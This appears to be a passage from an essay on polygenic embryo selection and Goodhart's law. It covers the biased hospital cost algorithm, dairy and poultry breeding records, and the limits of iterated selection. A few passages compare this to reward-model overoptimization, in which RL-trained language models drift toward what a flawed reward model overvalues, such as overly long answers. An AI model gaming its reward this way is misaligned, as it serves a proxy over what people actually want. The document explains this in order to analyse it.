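In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, this case is an "ignored shared cause," which makes regressional or extremal errors worse. They reserve the word "causal" for interventions, in which someone changes part of the system, whereas parents only choose among embryos that already exist. The remedy is the same under either label.

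Their strict definition does fit gene editing. In one of their examples, a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, editing an embryo's marker variants would raise its polygenic score without changing the causal variants nearby. Selection mostly avoids this, because an embryo that inherits a marker usually inherits the DNA around it too.

### Why extreme scores are a small worry

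Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches candidates so unusual that the relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think it was the main reason gold scores fell, because the winning responses became less and less like those in the reward model's training data.

An embryo chosen from ten typically has a polygenic score well within the range of the training data. If the couple's average score equals the population's, the highest-scoring embryo is expected to be 1.09 population standard deviations above the mean, at about the 86th percentile. Herasight trained its intelligence score on test results from 182,276 people, about 25,000 of whom would have had polygenic scores at least that high. *What embryo selection can't do (yet)* notes as a criticism that parents with so few embryos are unlikely to find a genetic outlier.

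The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than extreme values of the target, the candidates with the highest proxy values can be worse than those slightly below them. This requires a proxy that is occasionally far too high, but a polygenic score adds up thousands of small terms, so one wrong weight can rarely distort it that much.

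Some risk remains for traits where a higher or lower value isn't always better. Both very high and very low body mass index (BMI) are associated with poor health. A thin couple who chose the embryo with the lowest BMI score could raise their child's chance of being unhealthily thin, even if the score predicted BMI correctly.

Scores may also predict poorly in the 2060s because people's lives will have changed. That would happen even if nobody selected embryos, so it isn't a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which covers only effects that the optimization itself causes.

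### Who could game the score?

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Embryos can't do this because they have no goals and don't respond to the score, but companies can exploit the advertised figures that parents use as a proxy when choosing a company. A company can improve these figures without improving its polygenic score. The easiest way is to choose a flattering metric, as Nucleus did with its 14.3 IQ points and Genomic Prediction did with its 38% cut in diabetes risk.

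Of the four forms, this may be the one that misleads buyers most today, and better genetics won't fix it. Herasight argues that consumers will struggle to know whether their results mean anything unless companies validate their scores properly and are open about their methods. Yet the company later kept the weights of its own intelligence score secret. Buyers would be safer with a standard metric that sellers can't choose, such as the average gain over a random embryo.

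### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Reward models are mathematically similar to embryo selection, but a chatbot's answer matters much less than a child's health. The stakes are more comparable for a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year.

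The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict the next year's medical spending. Insurance records contain spending for everyone, and sicker people usually cost more. Yet Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it underestimated how sick Black patients were.

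The program automatically identified patients for enrollment if their scores were in the top 3%. This is 3.5 nats of selection pressure, more than twice as much as choosing one embryo from ten. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If the hospital had replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, the Black share of the patients identified for enrollment would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

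The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, on the same patients, with a different label for each.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

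All three models looked reasonably accurate by the usual measures, but the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. A 2026 audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, compared two lasso models that differed only in their label and again found that a health label substantially reduced the gap.

Companies that sell embryo scores face the same choice of label, and years of schooling are as convenient a proxy for intelligence as spending is for illness. Disease scores have the same problem as the hospital when their labels miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Comparing siblings removes part of that error, since siblings usually grow up with similar access to care.

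The two cases differ most in how quickly anyone can detect a bad label. The hospital's records contained each patient's score, later costs and later illnesses, so the researchers needed only a few years of data. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the developer could have found the problem before deployment by checking its predictions against linked insurance and clinical records. Even a small sample might have been enough, since *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the less biased label using data from 1,024 patients. Embryo selection companies can test a label on adult siblings, but the children's outcomes are decades away.

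The hospital algorithm was also easier to repair. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's structure but replaced its label with an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York regulators told the company Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings.

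A hospital with a corrected algorithm can score its patients again and enroll those it missed, although some will have gone without help in the meantime. An embryo company can also retrain its model, and couples with frozen embryos can have them scored again, but the choice can't be reversed once a child has been born.

### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

Embryos don't adapt to the score used to select them. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the next round starts from the changed model, so the model can drift toward whatever the reward model overvalues. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models produce very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. In embryo selection, the score doesn't affect which eggs and sperm the parents produce, so a flaw in the score doesn't make the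 embryos it overrates more common among the candidates.

Best-of-$n$ sampling resembles embryo selection more closely than reinforcement learning does, because sampling by itself doesn't change the language model. But developers can train a model on the winning responses and then sample again, so each round can build on the errors of the last. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2, a language model from Meta, was developed partly in this way.

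Parents select once per child. Even if that child also chooses among embryos, the second round comes a generation later, with a different partner's DNA and probably a different score. Animal breeders, by contrast, select the parents of every generation and can keep selecting for the same traits for decades.

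## What would happen if selection became much stronger?

Choosing one embryo from ten is weak selection, and it happens only once per child. It is weak because IVF yields few eggs and siblings' scores have only about half the variance of strangers' scores. Another round of selection has to wait until the child grows up. Making eggs from ordinary body cells could remove the limit on the number of eggs and cut the wait to months, and gene editing could add variants that neither parent carries. Nobody is known to have used these methods to raise a child's polygenic score, but farmers have selected animals strongly for many generations. Their records are the best evidence of what strong selection on a genetic proxy does.

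### More embryos or more rounds?

The gain from one round depends on $E_n$, the expected highest of $n$ draws from a bell curve. The highest draw tends to fall near the point $x$ that only $1/n$ of the curve lies beyond. Far from the mean, the share beyond $x$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$. Setting that equal to $1/n$ gives

$$E_n \approx \sqrt{2\ln n}$$

The approximation is too high for realistic batches, but it shows why extra embryos help less and less.

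| Embryos | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ | Exact $E_n$ | Gain in IQ points, Nucleus's score | Gain projected in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

A couple would need to choose from nearly 600 embryos to double the gain from choosing the best of ten. At Genomic Prediction's 2025 price of $650 per embryo, scoring 1,000 embryos would cost $650,000. Plentiful eggs would most help couples who now have two or three embryos, or none.

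The last column comes from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This requires a score that explains half of the variation in IQ, while Nucleus reports 19%. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* later estimated that common variants explain about a third of the variation in test results, which limits the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points.

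Shulman and Bostrom expected repeated selection to produce much larger changes. In iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, a laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this would fit several generations into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten each round would raise IQ by up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten.

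Gains from repeated rounds of selection add up because each round starts from the average of the parents selected in the previous one. Suppose 16 unrelated couples each make ten embryos and the laboratory keeps the best one from each couple. It crosses those 16 in pairs, makes ten embryos from each of the eight crosses, and repeats the process until one embryo is left. That takes five rounds and 310 embryos. If Nucleus's score stayed as accurate as the company reports, the gain would be about 36 points, compared with about 13 from picking the best of 310 embryos from one couple.

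Each of the 16 couples would supply only a sixteenth of the child's DNA. A couple could repeat the process with their own embryos alone, but that would mean crossing siblings, which raises the risk of recessive disease. Most people who go through IVF want a child who is genetically theirs, so demand for many rounds might be small even if the method worked.

### How close are the techniques?

In vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm from ordinary cells, already works in mice. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's team turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. The resulting pups lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own.

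In June 2026 the American company Conception announced that it had grown immature human eggs from stem cells, which it says is a first. *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes how its scientists turned blood cells into stem cells and grew those into miniature ovaries containing the eggs. The eggs had begun to assemble the machinery that pairs chromosomes before cell division, a step where mistakes can cause failed pregnancies. The company has not yet grown the eggs to maturity.

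Work on sperm is also incomplete. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania combined human stem cells with cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice. Some of the human cells reached an early stage of sperm production, but none matured fully (EARA, *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*). There are also claims that human sperm have been made entirely in the laboratory. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) discusses the scientific and safety problems that remain.

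Iterated selection needs both eggs and sperm that are reliable over several rounds. Cells also pick up new mutations as they grow in a dish. Polygenic scores don't account for new mutations, so a laboratory would have to screen for them separately in every round.

Editing many variants at once is probably further away. *Heritable polygenic editing* calculated that changing about ten variants per disease could cut the risk of some common diseases by more than 90%, but this assumes that geneticists know which variants are causal and can change them safely. Companies are starting with single genes. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making*, reports on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that is using cells to test its method for repairing disease-causing genes. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly told Soufi that editing many variants "may be quite a few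 years away," and he considers laboratory-made eggs and sperm a priority because they would give parents more embryos to choose from.

### Milk and fertility in Holstein cattle

For decades, American breeders selected Holstein dairy cows mainly for milk. Between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield per cow rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, and the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days.

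Changes in feed or farming could have caused either trend. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) rules this out by comparing two groups of Holsteins kept under the same conditions at the University of Minnesota, one unselected since 1964 and the other selected for milk. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected group but followed the national trends in the selected group, so selection for milk had lowered fertility.

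At roughly five years per generation, a change of 30 days over 40 years is less than four days per generation. A farmer would hardly have noticed that after one generation, and parents who select once would be equally unlikely to notice a side effect of that size in their child.

Breeders rank cattle with a selection index. The US Department of Agriculture lists the weights in its national indexes since 1971 (USDA, 2025).

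| Year | Weight on milk, fat and protein | Weight on fertility | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | 0% | First index |
| 1994 | 74% | 0% | Length of productive life and udder health added |
| 2003 | 55% | 7% | Fertility and ease of calving added |
| 2010 | 35% | 11% | Existing weights revised |
| 2025 | 39% | 6% | Existing weights revised |

Fertility stopped falling at about the time the index changed. The decline slowed in the mid-1990s, probably because cows that conceive easily stay in the herd longer, so selecting for a long productive life also favored fertility. Fertility began to rise in the early 2000s. Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline* reports that farmers needed 2.5 inseminations per conception on average in 2010 and 2.0 in 2020, while milk yields kept rising.

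Genetics explains only part of the recovery in fertility. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* points out that actual fertility improved more than genetic merit did, so better management must have helped, including programs that time insemination precisely. But genes still matter. Among cows that had calved once and were under the same breeding program, the top quarter for predicted fertility became pregnant 30 days sooner than the bottom quarter. The recovery is also incomplete, according to *Genome-Wide Association Study of Daughter Pregnancy Rate in Crossbred Dairy Cows*.

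### Chickens that grew too fast or fought too much

Broilers, chickens bred for meat, have changed even more than dairy cows. For *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised birds from old, unselected lines and a modern line on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds weighed 4.2 kilograms.

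The birds' legs and hearts did not keep up with their faster growth. Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg disorders in broiler chickens*, scored the walking of 51,000 British broilers at about 40 days old. More than 27% walked poorly, and 3.3% could barely walk. Fast growth also raises a bird's need for oxygen, so the heart has to pump blood harder through the lungs. In some birds the right side of the heart fails and fluid fills the abdomen. A world survey by Maxwell and Robertson estimated that 4.7% of broilers had this condition in the mid-1990s.

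Breeders have reduced these problems genetically, though lighting, feed and housing also affect them. *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* (Kapell et al., 2012) found that leg defects became less common once a breeding company selected against them, while still selecting for growth. The genetic conflict between growth and sound legs was fairly weak, so some birds did well on both, but breeders could find them only after they began recording leg defects.

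Breeding hens for egg production went wrong in another way. In a crowded cage, a hen can outlay her cagemates by pecking them, which makes them lay less or kills them. If aggression is heritable, breeding from the hens that lay the most can produce a more violent flock that lays fewer eggs.

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, selected whole cages instead. *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996) describes how he housed hens in family groups, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family based on the group's performance. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, and yearly production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed. Muir and James Craig later compared these birds with a commercial strain bred for the output of individual hens. In cages of 12, about 20% of the group-selected hens had died by 58 weeks,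 compared with 89% of the commercial hens. The strains also differed in other ways, so individual selection may not explain the whole gap.

Muir later ran a cleaner test on quail. He selected birds for their own weight and ignored their effect on cagemates. Over 23 hatches, selecting on this proxy made the flock no heavier, even though the proxy measured weight, and more birds died.

The human equivalent would be a score for something people gain partly at one another's expense, such as income or class rank. In a sibling study, a child who learns more looks the same as one who takes a larger share of the parents' attention, because both end up ahead of their brother. Intelligence scores show no sign of this problem so far, since higher-scoring children in Herasight's American sample were slightly less aggressive.

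### How breeders repair the proxy

None of these breeders started with a good proxy. They improved it by measuring the animals that selection produced, which they could do on an enormous scale. In *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, Cole reports that American dairy farmers have contributed more than 10 million genotypes to a national database, over nine million of them from females. When DNA-based selection began, many people asked whether farmers could record less about their cows. Cole considers it clear now that they can't, because progress depends on fresh data.

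Cattle breeders also see results quickly. In an example from *Modern Herds, Modern Hurdles* (McWhorter, 2025), a heifer born in March 2022 calves in April 2024, is pregnant again by that summer, and contributes a fertility record to the December 2024 evaluation. Cole describes generation intervals as close to the biological minimum.

Even the measure of fertility had to be corrected. The old formula assumed that farmers wait 50 days after a calving before they try to get the cow pregnant again. Many had begun to wait longer on purpose, which made their cows look less fertile, and the model wrongly treated part of this effect as genetic. In August 2026 the industry switched to a formula that uses each herd's actual waiting period. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) explains that the genetic trend, which had appeared to be falling, turned out to be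 rising. McWhorter describes a second distortion, which occurs because the most fertile daughters of a young bull get pregnant first. Their records arrive first and make him look better than he is. The proposed remedy is to leave out each first-time mother's record until she is three years old.

The weights in a breeding index also change. Breeders favored large cows for many years, until research showed that the index already included their extra milk but not their extra feed. Body size now has a negative weight of about 11%.

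Human embryo selection has some of these tools. Biobanks supply large samples, and companies can retrain scores and revise the weights in a health index. But it lacks quick feedback from the selected generation. Even dairy breeders took about three decades to add fertility to their index, although every farmer could see which cows failed to conceive.

Parents' mistakes accumulate much less than breeders' do, because parents select only once per child. Iterated selection would remove that protection.

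Whether breeders succeed also depends on how they define success. The dairy index measures lifetime profit, and fertility recovered because infertile cows cost money. USDA says that it assigns no monetary value to animal welfare.

### Would a linear score still work at the extremes?

Choosing from more embryos would not by itself take a score far outside its training range. If a couple's average score equals the population's, the best of 1,000 embryos is expected to score 2.3 population standard deviations above the mean. About 2,000 of the 182,276 people whose test results Herasight used would have scored at least that high. Five rounds of choosing one in ten would reach 5.4 standard deviations, but the highest score expected among those people is about 4.5. The training data therefore could not show whether the prediction holds at 5.4.

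Interactions between variants could make the score less accurate under much stronger selection. Suppose either of two variants adds one point to a trait, but having both adds no more than having one. If 10% of people carry each variant, a GWAS estimates an effect of 0.9 points for each, and the score gives a person with both 1.8 points. Only 1% of people have both, so the error barely affects the score's accuracy in the general population. But after several rounds of selection, nearly every embryo has both, and the score overstates their combined effect by 80%.

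Geneticists have found few cases in people where a variant's effect depends on the other variants a person carries, but selection could make rare combinations of variants common. Results from cattle weakly suggest that such interactions matter for some traits. Crossbred cows usually have better fertility and survival than purebred Holsteins, and one proposed explanation is interactions between variants, including those on the two copies of the same gene.

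Another problem is that more of a trait isn't always better. A trait's benefit might follow a parabola that peaks two standard deviations above the average. If a score predicted that trait as well as Nucleus's predicts IQ, one round of choosing from ten would give 88% of the benefit expected from a straight line. Five rounds would overshoot the peak and give 41% of the straight-line benefit for five rounds. The dairy index has avoided this problem so far. Profit is a curved function of the traits, but USDA's straight-line version has a correlation of 0.999 with it, and USDA updates the weights every few years as prices and herds change.

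Strong selection also alters the linkage disequilibrium that scores rely on. When breeders favor a useful variant, the DNA around it spreads too. Ma and colleagues counted 475 long stretches of unusually uniform DNA in the unselected Holsteins and 1,170 in those selected for 40 years. Harmful variants near a useful one can spread this way, and the team thinks this happened with variants that reduce fertility.

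Interactions and overshooting seem more serious than the loss of marker accuracy, which should be small over a few laboratory rounds. Two variants 100,000 letters apart separate in only about one in a thousand human eggs or sperm, so five rounds would break about 0.5% of the links between them.

The best counter-evidence is that plants and animals have kept responding to strong selection over many generations. *100 generations of selection for oil and protein in corn* (Dudley and Lambert, 2004) describes an experiment, begun at the University of Illinois in 1896, that raised the oil content of kernels from about 5% to about 20%, far outside the original range. *Genome-wide effects of long-term divergent selection* (Johansson, Pettersson and colleagues, 2010) covers two lines of chickens, one bred for high weight and the other for low weight, over 50 generations. The heavy birds became about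 nine times as heavy as the light ones, but some of the light ones had so little appetite that they starved.

Holsteins haven't run out of genetic variation either. Selection changed variant frequencies across roughly 40% of the genome in 40 years, but Ma and colleagues found no case where it had eliminated one version of a variant. Cole reports that genetic progress roughly doubled after breeders adopted DNA-based predictions, which are linear scores much like those for embryos.

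These results make it unlikely that intelligence or height would stop responding to selection after a few rounds. They are weaker evidence that a fixed score would keep predicting the response correctly. The Illinois breeders measured the oil in every generation, and dairy breeders update their predictions with each new set of cows. A laboratory that ran five rounds of embryo selection in two or three years would have to use the same human data every time, because none of the embryos in between would have grown up.
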